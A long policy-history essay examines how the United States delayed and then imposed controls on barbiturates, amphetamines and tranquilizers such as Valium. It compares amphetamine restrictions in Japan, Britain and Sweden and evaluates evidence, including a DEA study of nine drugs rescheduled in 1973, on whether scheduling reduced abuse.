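Nachlis describes four successive decisions that officials make after a drug is approved. They first decide whether the drug has a new risk, or one that its label does not cover. If it does, they decide whether the risk is bad enough to take the drug off the market, which is seldom the case. If not, they decide whether to restrict the drug or leave it alone. If they choose to restrict it, they decide who will do it, with what tool, and whether the tool is likely to work. The FDA could change labels, regulate advertising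 or reassess the drug scientifically. Congress and the White House could use law enforcement, create new restrictions or move the drug into a stricter class.

By the early 1950s, officials knew barbiturates were risky and wanted to restrict them without banning them. They got stuck on how to do it, because each tool was either too weak to change what doctors did or certain to meet strong opposition. Control over labels and advertising was one of the weak tools. Between January 1957 and March 1958, it took the FDA a meeting and over a dozen exchanges to persuade the maker of the tranquilizer Miltown to stop calling it "not addictive" in advertisements to doctors. Nachlis counts this as a major victory, given the agency's powers, though it probably changed few prescriptions.

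One part of the theory, that regulators dislike admitting they approved a bad drug, fits barbiturates and amphetamines less well. Companies were already selling both kinds of drug before the FDA had to approve new medicines, so the agency had no approval of its own to defend. Its shortage of legal powers and staff is a better explanation. In 1956 it had about 200 inspectors for all foods and drugs, and they could give only 5 to 8 percent of their time to the illicit trade in these pills, the equivalent of 10 to 16 full-time inspectors for the whole country.

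### Who stopped the stricter rules

The first serious federal attempt to control barbiturates came in 1947, when Representative Edith Nourse Rogers introduced a bill to put them under the Harrison Narcotic Act, the law that governed opiates and cocaine. Newspapers had been running stories about sleeping pills for years, and a parents' association official had called them "America's Opium". Surgeon General Thomas Parran supported the bill, but it failed. Doctors, pharmacists and drug companies opposed it because they wanted to keep their independence. Harry Anslinger, whose Federal Bureau of Narcotics enforced the Harrison Act, also opposed it because he did not want his agents policing ordinary families and their doctors.

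The FDA's weakness was only part of the problem, since the agency had helped with the bill. The only strict system available was the Harrison Act, which was designed for imported drugs and criminal sellers, and few people wanted to apply it to a patient with insomnia. Nobody had yet designed anything between that system and an ordinary prescription.

In 1951 the fight was over who had to prove that a drug was dangerous. The FDA wanted the head of its parent agency to draw up a list of prescription-only drugs. A company that objected would have to show that its drug was safe. According to Rasmussen, negotiations among the interested groups had broken down by the end of 1950. Manufacturers refused to let the FDA decide which drugs needed a prescription. The main association of retail druggists supported giving the FDA that power, but wanted pharmacists to decide on refills of drugs the FDA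 left off the list. The American Medical Association insisted that only doctors could decide.

Politics outside medicine made agreement harder still. Oscar Ewing, the official who would have controlled the list, was a prominent supporter of national health insurance, and conservatives in Congress did not want to give him more power. Representative Joseph O'Hara's amendment removed the list from the Durham-Humphrey bill, so the FDA had to bring a test case in court if a company disputed that its drug was dangerous. The agency accepted this to save the rest of the bill.

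The O'Hara amendment probably did little to delay control of barbiturates and amphetamines, because the new prescription rule covered them anyway. But the amendment kept the burden of proof on the government, which mattered a great deal when tranquilizers arrived.

Congress passed the Boggs Act a week after Durham-Humphrey. It set minimum prison sentences for narcotics but left barbiturates out, even though Isbell had argued that they were more addictive than any other drug. In 1956 the subcommittee that produced the congressional report called for immediate federal controls on barbiturates and amphetamines. Congress toughened the narcotics laws that year but again did nothing about the pills.

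In 1963 the presidential commission asked the American Medical Association what counted as "legitimate medical use" of these drugs and how far the law should limit their use in practice. The Association did not answer. It said that it opposed regulation and offered guidance only if the commission would "extend the deadline considerably". Without a standard, Congress could regulate the people who made and sold the pills, but it had no agreed basis for telling a doctor that a prescription was wrong. The Senate passed a control bill in 1964, but the Association and the drug manufacturers' lobby stopped it in the House.

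A year later the House passed a similar bill by 402 votes to 0. The CBS broadcast had changed the mood, and the bill now made it a federal crime to counterfeit a company's drugs. King says the industry supported the bill in exchange for this provision. It protected the large companies against cheap copies of their brands, and their lobbyists worked for the bill.

In 1970, Congress disagreed over how strictly to control amphetamines. The Senate put them in Schedule II, and the FDA agreed. The House put them in the less strict Schedule III. When Representative Claude Pepper tried to move them to Schedule II, colleagues objected, and one mentioned the drug manufacturers in his home district. The final law largely followed the House, but officials moved the drugs to Schedule II by regulation the next year.

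That last step fits poorly with Nachlis's argument, because it was strict post-marketing regulation and took about a year. Regulators could evidently move fast once there was a strict class that still allowed medical use, which they had lacked before 1970. It may also have helped that many companies made amphetamine, so no single firm had as much to lose as the owners of the new tranquilizers.

### How the tranquilizers stayed out

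Miltown and Equanil went on sale in 1955, and by the next year nearly one American in twenty had tried Miltown. Hoffmann-La Roche followed with Librium and Valium in the early 1960s, and Valium became the country's best-selling drug in 1968. Officials suspected early on that such drugs could be addictive, but in 1957 Robert Felix, the head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told an inquirer that nobody knew whether they were, and thought it might take ten years to find out. His institute also wanted to go on studying drug treatments and did not want strict rules on them.

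Congress left tranquilizers out of the 1965 law to avoid a fight with their makers. The FDA promised to use its new powers to add them soon. It proposed to add Miltown and Equanil in 1966 and Librium and Valium in 1967.

The companies demanded hearings. The legal test was potential for abuse, but the hearings turned into arguments about addiction, on which the FDA had little data. Officials confirmed the controls on Miltown and Equanil in 1967 and those on Roche's drugs, Librium and Valium, in 1969. They concluded only that patients could develop tolerance to Roche's drugs and that doctors had not often reported it. Miltown's maker went to court and lost in 1969. Roche also went to court, and won in 1973 because the government had not provided certain documents at the original hearing.

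Meanwhile, Congress was writing the Controlled Substances Act. Senator Thomas Dodd wanted the tranquilizers in Schedule III and complained that Roche's lobbyists had overrun both chambers. President Nixon's officials wanted a tough law on heroin, LSD and marijuana before the November elections and did not want a quarrel over Valium to delay it. The Senate's final bill put tranquilizers in Schedule IV, while the House left them out. The law Nixon signed covered Miltown but not Librium or Valium.

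Joseph Califano lobbied for Roche during these years and later became Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. In a memoir, he recalled making the company's case to Carl Albert, a leader of the House, who pulled a container of Valium from his pocket and said, "These pills aren't dangerous". Califano also took credit for the long delays and for the creation of Schedule V, which he said was meant for Roche's drugs. A lobbyist writing three decades later may overstate his influence, and the drugs did not end up in Schedule V. But Califano later called the episode "a dark moment" in his career, and he had little reason to invent a story he was ashamed of.

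By 1973 Roche expected to lose the next round in court, so it agreed to have its drugs placed in Schedule IV, but the rule did not take effect until 1975. When Congress asked why, the FDA replied that it had "somewhat lost track of the entire proceeding" amid court cases and reorganisations.

Control of Valium came ten years after the FDA's promise. The agency took two years to propose it, the hearings took two more, the court case took four, and another two passed after the company had agreed. Nachlis's theory accounts well for the hearings and the lawsuit, in which a rich company used every right of appeal against an agency with few lawyers. The last two years look more like ordinary disorganisation. Valium then came under the same refill limit that had applied to barbiturates since 1966.

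### Patients and street users

The historian David Herzberg gives a different kind of explanation, about who the users were. In Herzberg's account, American law divided people who took addictive drugs into two groups. Patients, whom officials imagined as white and respectable, got consumer protection and easy access to legal supplies. People who bought drugs on the street, whom officials more often imagined as poor or nonwhite, got police and prison. Herzberg calls the legal trade a "white market". One of his papers has the title *Entitled to Addiction?*

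The 1956 congressional report recommended harsher treatment for narcotics offences than for those involving barbiturates and amphetamines. It proposed at least five years in prison for a first offence of selling narcotics, with no leniency for sellers who were addicts themselves. For barbiturates and amphetamines, it recommended better education for doctors and pharmacists, treatment for users and "proper penalties" for unauthorised possession. Yet the same report noted research at Lexington which found that the physical effects of barbiturate addiction were worse than those of narcotic addiction.

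June describes Tex Palmer and his son Bill, drug wholesalers in Houston who bought amphetamines legally from manufacturers. Bill emptied 50,000 pills into the trunk of a Corvette to sell at truck stops. Their crime was failing to label the pills properly, which carried a fine of up to $1,000 and a short jail term. The FDA first charged them in 1961, but a judge suspended their first sentences, and they did not go to jail until 1964. By contrast, a 1956 law allowed the death penalty for selling heroin to a minor.

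June argues that Congress created powers to protect consumers from companies and later used them to police people. The 1965 law fits this argument, because it let FDA inspectors carry guns and make arrests but placed few demands on doctors. Politicians also found street drugs an easier target. Dean Markham, who helped run the 1963 commission, told the White House that spending a little on street drugs could accomplish a great deal, and wrote on one memo that "narcotics will be big in ’64!!"

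It is hard to tell how much of this division came from race and how much from the fact that patients got their pills from doctors. Either way, the division helps explain the delay. Officials had made narcotics law so harsh that they were unwilling to apply it to patients, and for years they had no milder law to use instead.

### Did caution protect patients?

Many doctors thought the slow pace was right. The New York committee ranked barbiturates among the ten most valuable drugs available. People with epilepsy depended on them, and doctors had nothing better for anxiety and insomnia. According to TIME, two Washington researchers polled colleagues in the 1950s, and most considered their barbiturate prescriptions necessary or at least legitimate. The doctors said they would gladly switch when something better came along. Because they were judging their own work, the poll is weak evidence that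 the prescriptions were sound, but it is better evidence that the doctors felt they had no alternative.

It was also unclear where treatment ended. The anthropologist Margaret Mead told a Senate hearing that Americans distrusted any chemical that made life feel easier, and also believed that technology should solve every problem. Given the strains of modern life, she thought a stimulant in the morning and a tranquilizer at night might sometimes be useful. Richard Crout, a senior FDA official, said in 1978 that science could not settle whether doctors prescribed too much, because the answer depended on people's values. On this view, the American Medical Association's silence in 1963 was partly honest, because there may have been no medical standard to give.

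These are good arguments against the 1947 bill, and against any rule that would have cut off dependent patients suddenly. They are much weaker against record-keeping, which did not restrict patients' access to the drugs, or against a limit on refills. Under the New York committee's 1945 proposal, a patient with epilepsy could still get authorised refills for six months before the doctor had to write a new prescription.

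## How did Japan, Britain and Sweden restrict the same drugs?

Japan, Britain and Sweden each restricted amphetamines after people had begun injecting them, and each country has counts of users or arrests from the time the rules changed. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they can compare what happened before and after a policy that a government changed for its own reasons. But a worried government usually changes several things at once, so it can be hard to tell which of them worked.

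### Japan

Methamphetamine, a close relative of amphetamine, was on sale in Japan by 1941 under the name Philopon. According to Tamura (1989), the armed forces supplied it to pilots and night workers during the war, and drug companies sold the leftover stock to the public afterwards. By 1954 Japan had about 550,000 chronic users and 2 million former ones.

An early restriction in Japan made things worse. In August 1949 the health ministry banned production of stimulant tablets and powder but not the liquid form. Users switched to injecting, which had been uncommon and did more damage, and hospital admissions for stimulant addiction in Tokyo rose sharply. The ministry then banned all production, in 1950 according to Tamura or in 1949 according to Nagahama (1968). Many companies kept making the drug for the black market.

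In 1951 a new Japanese law made unauthorised possession and use of amphetamines a crime. Licensed manufacturers could supply only researchers and approved medical institutions, and the ministry could set a production quota every three months. The United States had no quotas for these drugs until nearly two decades later. Morimoto (1957) reports that after the law passed, nobody found any authorised amphetamine being sold illegally. But the number of addicts did not fall, partly because secret laboratories could easily make the drug from ephedrine, a common medicine. Criminal syndicates took over production and distribution.

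Nagahama gives the arrests for each year:

| Year | New measures | People arrested |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Ban on unauthorised possession and use | 17,528 |
| 1952 | | 18,521 |
| 1953 | Centralised national police force | 38,514 |
| 1954 | Longer sentences, hospital treatment for addicts | 55,664 |
| 1955 | Controls on ingredients, national education campaign | 32,145 |
| 1956 | | 5,233 |
| 1957 | | 803 |
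| 1958 | | 271 |

Arrests depend on police work as well as drug use, and Morimoto warned that offences had become harder to detect. The health ministry's anonymous surveys are better evidence. In May 1954, 1.8 percent of 127,142 respondents said they were using the drug. The share was 1.4 percent a year later and 0.4 percent in November 1956. Each time, another 7 or 8 percent said they had used it in the past, so the three samples were probably similar. Use seems to have fallen by about three quarters, which is less than the fall in arrests.

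Most of that drop came after May 1955, and in August the government controlled ephedrine and other ingredients. The timing suggests that these controls helped, since the laboratories needed those chemicals. But hospital beds for addicts also rose from about 250 in 1954 to 2,100 in 1955, with some of the treatment compulsory, and the campaign headquarters printed 385,000 posters and 470,000 leaflets in 1956. The longer sentences are a less likely cause, because only 228 people received more than two years in 1955, a year with 19,515 indictments. The threat of a long sentence may still have deterred some people.

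Japan was also recovering from the war. A Dr Kato, quoted in an article in the Ann Arbor District Library's archive, noted that suicide peaked in the same decade as amphetamine abuse and thought that better national morale, along with the legal controls, may have ended the epidemic. The Canadian researcher Reginald Smart reviewed the evidence on drug restrictions around the world in *Effects of legal restraint on the use of drugs* (1976). He had no doubt that Japan's measures together had worked, but could not tell how much the law had contributed.

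Some stimulant users may have moved to heroin, but substitution on a large scale looks unlikely. The number of people involved in heroin cases rose from 954 in 1955 to 2,265 in 1961 as stimulant use was falling, and Nagahama presents the two trends together. But Japan had only about 40,000 drug addicts at the 1961 peak, less than a tenth of the earlier number of chronic stimulant users. When officials recorded why narcotics addicts had started, switching from stimulants made up only 1.7 percent of the answers in 1962.

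Stimulants came back in 1970. Gangs now smuggled them in from other Asian countries, where Japanese controls on manufacturers and ingredients did not apply. Arrests reached a second peak of 24,372, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Drug Offenders*. In 1985 police seized a record haul of nearly 300 kilograms, with no apparent effect on the street price.

### Britain and injectable methamphetamine

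In Britain, the Drugs (Prevention of Misuse) Act 1964 made it an offence to possess amphetamines without a prescription or other authority. Doctors could still prescribe them, and in 1966 they wrote 5.2 million prescriptions for amphetamines and related drugs, according to *Amphetamine prescriptions* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The number fell to 3.9 million in 1968, but without figures from before 1964 it is hard to say whether the Act contributed to the fall.

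By 1967 the main worry in Britain was injectable methamphetamine, sold as Methedrine. In 1968 the British Medical Association, the Ministry of Health and the major manufacturers agreed to reduce production, withdraw the drug from retail pharmacies and supply it only to hospitals. The agreement had no legal force, and the parties could put it into effect quickly and with little publicity.

The psychiatric researcher R. de Alarcón happened to be halfway through a four-year survey of drug abuse in an area south of London. *An epidemiological evaluation of a public health measure* (de Alarcón, 1972) reports the results, and Smart gives the main figures. In a sample of 800 drug abusers, about 40 had injected Methedrine regularly before July 1968, and by 1969 only two did. The price of an ampoule rose sharply, and in 1969 and 1970 there was almost no Methedrine on the street. Court cases for possession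 stopped.

The higher price helps to rule out the possibility that users had simply lost interest, because dealers would then have had to charge less. A higher price and fewer users suggest a shortage, as did de Alarcón's interviews with users. The interviews also gave no sign that people had replaced Methedrine with another drug, though most already took several drugs and probably continued with the others.

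The study covered only one area and about 40 regular injectors, and it had no similar area for comparison where pharmacies kept selling the drug. Smart thought no other major change had affected the result, but Britain also confined heroin prescribing to clinics and hospitals at about this time, which could have changed the habits of anyone who injected both drugs. Even so, a fall from about 40 injectors to two within roughly a year, right after the supply stopped, is hard to attribute to chance. This is the best evidence from any of the three countries that a restriction worked by itself.

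### Britain and barbiturates

British governments were much slower to restrict barbiturates. In 1972 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert advisers, concluded that their use would be difficult to control by law and recommended voluntary methods, as a minister recalled in Hansard (1978). Pharmacists in England dispensed 8.3 million barbiturate prescriptions in the year to June 1974, according to Hansard (1975).

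From 1975 to 1977, a group of doctors and dentists used government money to run the Campaign on the Use and Restriction of Barbiturates (CURB). They tried to persuade colleagues to prescribe less and patients to ask for less. When a member of Parliament wanted the government to advise doctors against starting new patients on barbiturates, the health minister David Owen declined to interfere with "doctors' professional judgment" (Hansard, 1976).

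Barbiturate prescribing fell during the campaign, but it had already been falling. Barbiturates had been the most commonly prescribed group until about eight years before *Are barbiturates obsolete as hypnotics and sedatives?* was published during the campaign, and newer sedatives had since overtaken them. In Northern Ireland, the number of barbiturate prescriptions did not fall faster by a statistically significant margin during the campaign, but the total quantity of barbiturate sleeping pills did fall faster than before. The campaign's main effect there was therefore to make each prescription smaller.

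Parliament put barbiturates in Class B, the middle of Britain's three classes of controlled drugs, through *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Modification) Order 1984* (1984). The change took effect in January 1985, eleven years after the United States moved the main barbiturates to Schedule II. The government said that United Nations drug treaties required it, and the House of Lords approved it with almost no discussion, according to Hansard (1984).

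Prescribing had already fallen before the order, as doctors moved to benzodiazepines, the family that includes Valium. These and other newer sleeping pills have now almost entirely replaced barbiturates, according to DrugWise. Barbiturates also disappeared from the illicit market, because doctors prescribed very few and nobody made them illegally. This was a gain because barbiturates were so dangerous in overdose, but many patients had switched to drugs that could also cause dependence.

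### Sweden

Swedish companies at first sold amphetamine over the counter, and advertising recommended it to everyone from students to tired housewives. The government then made it prescription-only and later tightened the rules on prescribing. Boekhout van Solinge, in *Swedish drug control system*, reports that most occasional users stopped, but the number of regular and addicted users grew. Some people changed to phenmetrazine, a slimming drug that doctors thought was not habit-forming, until the government restricted that as well. Others bought from a black market, which was easy to supply because pharmacies in Spain and some other countries sold stimulants without a prescription.

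In April 1965 about ten Stockholm doctors tried the opposite approach and began prescribing stimulants and opiates to addicts, but soon only one, Sven-Erik Åhström, was left. The project started with ten patients and eventually had more than 200. Åhström let patients decide their own doses and take home several days' supply, and they could come back for more if they ran out. A few patients helped to prescribe and distribute the drugs.

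Boekhout van Solinge puts the quantity prescribed at four million doses of amphetamine over the two years, while Smart puts it at more than six million doses of stimulants in 1966 alone. Even the lower figure is nearly 20,000 doses per patient. Police regularly found the prescribed drugs on people outside the project, so diversion was almost certainly common. The project ended in 1967 after a girl who was not a patient died from amphetamine and morphine that a patient had given her.

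From July 1967 doctors needed a licence to prescribe stimulants and could no longer prescribe them for addiction. The government also doubled most maximum penalties and more than doubled the number of police working on the illegal trade. In 1969 it increased both again.

Nils Bejerot, a doctor who worked for the Stockholm police, thought that injecting spread like an infection, and faster when drugs were easy to get. To test this, he had nurses check arrested people's arms for needle marks. *Missbruk, dödlighet och dödsorsaker*, a later study by Bejerot and Bejerot of deaths in the same group, reports that the nurses found 3,424 injectors and 9,362 people who did not inject between 1965 and 1970. The share with needle marks rose while doctors were prescribing freely and fell after the policy changed. Bejerot concluded that liberal prescribing had set off an epidemic and that restriction had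 reversed it. Swedish governments have used this argument to support strict drug laws ever since.

Other researchers have found several problems with it. The sample consisted of people the police chose to arrest, so a change in police priorities could change the share of injectors even if drug use in the city stayed the same. The Swedish researchers Leif Lenke and Börje Olsson pointed out that needle marks had become more common before 1965, and that injecting was increasing in most of Europe at the time. They also found that only four of the eleven deaths often blamed on the project happened while it was running.

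The Norwegian researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog reanalysed Bejerot's figures together with data from later years. He used a time-series method, which estimates how much a series normally drifts and then tests whether it shifted by more than that when the policy changed. He found no statistically significant effect from the 1967 reversal. The reversal may still have had a modest effect, since one would be hard to detect in a short, noisy series, but the result removes most of the support for Bejerot's claim.

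Later figures also fit the claim badly. The share of Stockholm remand prisoners with needle marks rose from about 20 percent in 1965 to about 50 percent in 1972, five years after the reversal, according to Knutsson's *Swedish Drug Markets and Drugs Policy*. Heavier policing of drugs could have caused some of that rise. From 1968 the Prosecutor General told prosecutors to drop cases of possession for personal use, and over the next four years raised the amount that counted as personal. Sweden was becoming more lenient with users even as it got tougher on dealers, so it is misleading to treat the whole period as one of restriction.

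### What Smart made of the evidence

Smart concluded that drug restrictions work best when governments put pressure on "ethically motivated and well regulated agencies", such as drug companies and doctors. In Smart's view, the best-documented successes were against the British and Swedish amphetamine epidemics and a similar one in Washington, DC, in 1972. This is plausible because regulators can find a manufacturer and revoke its licence, and the British agreement needed only a few organisations to cooperate.

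The results for illegal drugs were less clear. After Britain moved heroin prescribing into clinics, convictions for possessing opiates or cocaine rose from 464 in 1967 to 1,868 in 1973, and Smart could not say whether the clinics had helped. Cutting off the supply of one drug could also lead users to switch to a similar one. In 1936 the government of Sinkiang, in western China, stopped exporting charas, a form of cannabis, to India. Indian consumption of charas fell to nothing by 1946, but consumption of two other forms, ganja and bhang, rose by 30 and 49 percent.

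Smart did not think any of this evidence was strong. The ideal study would measure drug use before and after a restriction, both where it applied and in a similar place where it did not. Smart found no study that met even a loose version of this standard, and wrote that "a very few allow any firm conclusion at all". A cut in the legal supply of amphetamines was almost the only restriction anyone had studied by itself. Nobody had measured the separate effect of longer sentences, police raids or international treaties.

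Smart's conclusion about Sweden is firmer than the evidence allows. Smart credited "legal restraints alone" with ending all three epidemics, but had noted earlier in the review that Sweden changed its prescribing rules, penalties and policing together. Given this and Skog's reanalysis, Sweden is better left off the list, which leaves Britain and Washington, two local episodes with fairly short follow-up.

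Simple before-and-after comparisons are also a problem in all these cases, because they attribute the whole decline to the new rule. Smart's amphetamine successes involved sudden epidemics, and governments tend to act when an epidemic is near its worst, so some of these epidemics would have faded anyway. This objection is weaker for Britain, where use fell quickly and the price rose, than for Japan, where the decline took several years and came during a general recovery.

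Japan's experience also shows a limit to Smart's rule. After the 1951 law took effect, the authorised suppliers apparently complied, but arrests tripled over the next three years because other people knew how to make the drug.

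## Did reclassification reduce use and harm in the United States?

American doctors prescribed far less amphetamine after it moved to Schedule II. Prescriptions fell by about 40 percent in 1971 and by another 40 percent in 1972, according to Nachlis, which left them at about 36 percent of their 1970 level. Amphetamine then stayed out of favour for about two decades.

Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. Gropper (1975), in *Evaluating Drug Control Effectiveness*, found that prescriptions for stimulants of all kinds had peaked in 1969, when journalists were already exposing diet doctors. But the fall of nearly two thirds in two years was steep, and it came just as refills ended and production quotas began. Nachlis's figures do not separate the effects of those two rules or show how many doctors had changed their minds about the drug.

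Barbiturate prescriptions also fell in the 1970s, but less steeply, and mainly because doctors switched patients to tranquilizers and other sedatives.

Prescription counts measure only legal use. A person who lost a prescription could buy pills on the street or take a more harmful drug. The best early evidence on harm came from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which had an interest in showing that scheduling worked.

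### A test of nine drugs

Bernard Gropper, who worked in the DEA's science office, compared reports of abuse before and after the government tightened control of nine drugs in 1973. Federal scheduling applies nationwide, so he compared drugs instead of places.

Five of the nine were previously unscheduled appetite suppressants with a stimulant effect. Three went into Schedule III in June and two into Schedule IV in July. Methaqualone, a sedative that is not a barbiturate, went straight into Schedule II in October. The last three, the barbiturates amobarbital, pentobarbital and secobarbital, moved from Schedule III to Schedule II in November. Gropper's main source of data started too late to cover amphetamine's move in 1971.

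That source was the Drug Abuse Warning Network, which collected reports from hundreds of emergency rooms, hospital wards, crisis centres and medical examiners. Each report of a drug in an abuse case counted as one mention. More facilities joined the network during the study, so the number of mentions could rise even if abuse did not. Gropper therefore divided the mentions by the number of facilities of each type and added the results. For example, if 100 emergency rooms reported 500 mentions of a drug and 20 medical examiners reported 10, the rate would be 5 plus 0.5, or 5.5.

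Gropper calculated this rate for eight months on either side of the change for the appetite suppressants, and ten months for the sedatives. The comparison group was every other drug in the network whose legal status had not changed at that time. The last column of the table shows the drug's fall minus the comparison group's.

| Drug | Change in 1973 | Fall in abuse reports | Fall for other drugs | Net difference (percentage points) |
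|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzphetamine | Into Schedule III | 68.3% | 2.4% | 65.9 |
| Phendimetrazine | Into Schedule III | 49.4% | 2.4% | 47.0 |
| Chlorphentermine | Into Schedule III | 41.2% | 2.4% | 38.8 |
| Diethylpropion | Into Schedule IV | 27.7% | 2.4% | 25.3 |
| Phentermine | Into Schedule IV | 14.8% | 2.4% | 12.4 |
| Methaqualone | Into Schedule II | 46.4% | 1.1% | 45.3 |
| Pentobarbital | From III to II | 29.7% | 8.7% | 21.0 |
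| Secobarbital | From III to II | 15.9% | 8.7% | 7.2 |
| Amobarbital | From III to II | 14.2% | 8.7% | 5.5 |

Reports fell for all nine drugs, each time by more than in the comparison group, but the size of the difference varied a lot. Methaqualone reports almost halved while reports of other drugs barely changed. For secobarbital, the most commonly reported of the three barbiturates, the trend in other drugs could account for more than half of the fall. But the barbiturates' comparison group apparently still included methaqualone, so their true difference may have been somewhat larger.

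Gropper used a binomial test to check whether chance could explain the pattern. If control had no effect, each drug would be as likely to fall by more than the comparison group as by less. The chance of all nine falling by more would then be one half to the ninth power, or 1 in 512 (about 0.2 percent). Gropper therefore reported 99.8 percent confidence that the pattern was not due to chance.

This overstates the evidence because the results for the nine drugs were not independent. People abused the three barbiturates in similar ways, the government reclassified all three on the same day, and Gropper measured them against the same comparison group. The nine drugs changed status on only four dates. If drugs that changed on the same date tended to rise and fall together, there were effectively four independent results, and the probability of four larger falls out of four by chance is 1 in 16.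 The test also ignores size, so amobarbital's 5.5 points count as much as benzphetamine's 65.9.

The results for the appetite suppressants also depend heavily on the correction for new facilities. In one set of these drugs, the number of mentions before the correction fell only from 257 to 245. Gropper had to account for the network's growth, but the method gave a small emergency room the same weight as a large one. As a check, Gropper measured the drugs' share of all mentions and reached the same basic conclusion, so the correction probably did not create the falls, though it could have changed their size.

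A more serious problem is that a single figure for the months before control cannot show whether abuse was already falling. Doctors had been prescribing fewer barbiturates for several years by 1973. The size of the decline also depends on the starting quarter in Gropper's counts, which are not corrected for the number of facilities. Facilities reported secobarbital 1,559 times in the summer quarter of 1973 and 1,930 times in the autumn quarter, when it was reclassified. By the summer quarter of 1974, the count was 1,442, which was 8 percent lower than the previous summer but 25 percent lower than the autumn. Methaqualone reports fell in every quarter, from 1,487 to 795, which makes the drug's decline more convincing. But the quarterly counts begin only three months before methaqualone was controlled, and all the data end in September 1974, too early to show whether the improvement lasted.

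The DEA wanted the study to support its later scheduling decisions, which matters most when judging Gropper's claim that control had no serious side effects. To find out whether patients had lost access to medicine, Gropper asked medical staff at the DEA and the National Institute on Drug Abuse, who knew of few complaints, and searched the DEA's files, where he found three. But patients who could not get a drug would be more likely to complain to a doctor than to a law enforcement agency. Gropper also checked 294 federal cases that involved the nine drugs, and judged that control had turned an otherwise law-abiding user into an offender in only seven of them. But most possession arrests were local, and Gropper had no figures for those.

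The abuse reports are more trustworthy, because they came from hospitals and other outside facilities, and Gropper published the weak barbiturate results along with the strong ones. The reports make it likely that control reduced methaqualone abuse, at least for a year, but the evidence that it reduced barbiturate abuse is weaker.

### Why the barbiturates responded less

Gropper noticed that drugs controlled for the first time generally showed larger falls than drugs moved to a stricter schedule. This suggested that most of the benefit came from the first set of controls. The barbiturates had been under record-keeping rules and refill limits since 1966, so there was less for Schedule II to change.

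Another explanation is that barbiturate users depended less on current prescriptions. Gropper compared monthly abuse reports with monthly prescriptions from July 1973 to September 1974. For methaqualone, the correlation was 0.95, so prescriptions statistically accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in abuse reports. For secobarbital, a barbiturate, the correlation was 0.22, and prescriptions accounted for only 5 percent.

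Gropper also fitted a straight line to each drug's figures and estimated that, if doctors stopped prescribing the drugs, 56 reports a month would remain for methaqualone and 534 for secobarbital. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, and any two falling series will correlate, whatever the reason. Still, they fit Gropper's view that secobarbital users got much of their supply through diversion, which new prescription rules could not cut off so quickly.

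Most methaqualone users did not have their own prescription either. Prescriptions were the source in 22 percent of methaqualone reports both before control and a year later, when the total number of reports had almost halved. The supply from other sources must therefore have shrunk about as fast as the supply from prescriptions. This makes sense if the other sources were mostly people reselling or sharing recently prescribed pills.

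### Did the lighter schedules matter?

Nachlis argues that scheduling had few effects on drugs in Schedules III and IV. Gropper's results seem to contradict this. Reports of the appetite suppressants in Schedule III fell by 39 to 66 points more than reports of other drugs, and reports of those in Schedule IV fell by 12 and 25 points more.

But Nachlis was mainly concerned with how many people took the tranquilizers, which were far more popular, over a decade. Gropper counted cases that reached a hospital, crisis centre or medical examiner over a few months, and the appetite suppressants were a small part of the problem. By Gropper's measure, benzphetamine had a rate of 0.5 before control, compared with 61 for methaqualone.

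Tranquilizer prescriptions fell by about a quarter between 1973 and 1980, from a peak of 100 million a year. The decline started two years before Librium and Valium entered Schedule IV in 1975, and it continued as former first lady Betty Ford and television producer Barbara Gordon spoke publicly about their addictions to tranquilizers. Even FDA officials mostly credited changing public attitudes rather than regulation. Prescriptions for benzodiazepines such as Valium fell from about 90 million a year to 70 million, but rose to 81 million by 1985 as doctors turned to a newer benzodiazepine, Xanax.

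Nachlis therefore has the better case on tranquilizers. Schedule IV allowed five refills in six months, so a patient who saw a doctor twice a year would hardly have noticed the change. The lighter schedules may have had more effect on appetite suppressants, but eight months of small numbers is weak evidence.

### Six doctors in Washington

Even Schedule II did not limit how many new prescriptions a doctor could write. In 1972, the year after amphetamine entered Schedule II, its use surged among heroin addicts in Washington, DC. Street heroin had become scarce and weak, and amphetamine tablets were easy to get. Smart reports that six doctors wrote 12,602 amphetamine prescriptions in a few months, or about 2,100 each. Some retail pharmacies were also supplying heroin dealers.

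In September 1972 the police, treatment agencies and the local medical society agreed on a plan. Drug companies shipped less amphetamine to the city. Under new guidelines, doctors were to prescribe it only for narcolepsy and for hyperactive children. A court gave one of the high-prescribing doctors what Smart calls "a harsh sentence", and the newspapers covered the campaign widely.

Over the next three months, the share of urine samples containing amphetamine fell from 36.3 to 17 percent at a treatment centre, and from 17.6 to 5 percent among people in court cases. The price of a tablet rose from $3.61 to $8.30, and users said tablets were hard to find. The higher price suggests a real shortage, as it did with Methedrine in Britain. Urine tests are better evidence than arrests or users' own accounts because they detect whether someone has taken the drug.

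Three months is a short time, and Smart gives no figures from a similar city without the campaign. It is also impossible to tell how much of the decline came from smaller shipments, the guidelines, or other doctors' fear of prison. But Schedule II had not stopped six doctors from supplying much of the city's illicit market, and use fell only after local officials and the drug companies acted directly against that supply.

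### What people took instead

The addicts in Washington had turned to amphetamine when heroin ran short, and controls on amphetamines and barbiturates could similarly lead users to switch to other drugs. President Kennedy had warned in 1962 that "society's gains will be illusory" if new kinds of drugs replaced the old ones.

Researchers at the National Institutes of Health concluded in 1969 that the 1965 law had increased prescriptions and refills for tranquilizers, which it did not cover, as people moved away from the more tightly controlled drugs. According to Attorney General John Mitchell, doctors wrote 158 million prescriptions for mood-altering and sedative drugs in 1965. The total for 1970 was between 202 and 214 million, depending on the source. About 39 percent of the 1970 prescriptions were for tranquilizers and 29 percent were for sedatives and sleeping drugs.

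The 1965 law was probably not the main reason doctors turned to tranquilizers. Tranquilizer use had been growing quickly since 1955, Valium was new, and its maker advertised it heavily. The law's refill limits gave doctors one more reason to choose Valium, but the law did not reduce the total number of prescriptions.

Something similar happened after 1970. Gropper's figures for 1969 to 1974 show that as amphetamine prescriptions fell, prescriptions for other stimulants tended to rise, and as barbiturate prescriptions fell, those for other sedatives rose. Total sedative prescriptions kept growing until 1971 and then declined by only about 3 percent a year. One of the other sedatives, methaqualone, had the highest abuse rate of Gropper's nine drugs before it was controlled, higher even than secobarbital's. The government's earlier controls on amphetamines and barbiturates therefore probably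 helped popularize some of the drugs it controlled in 1973.

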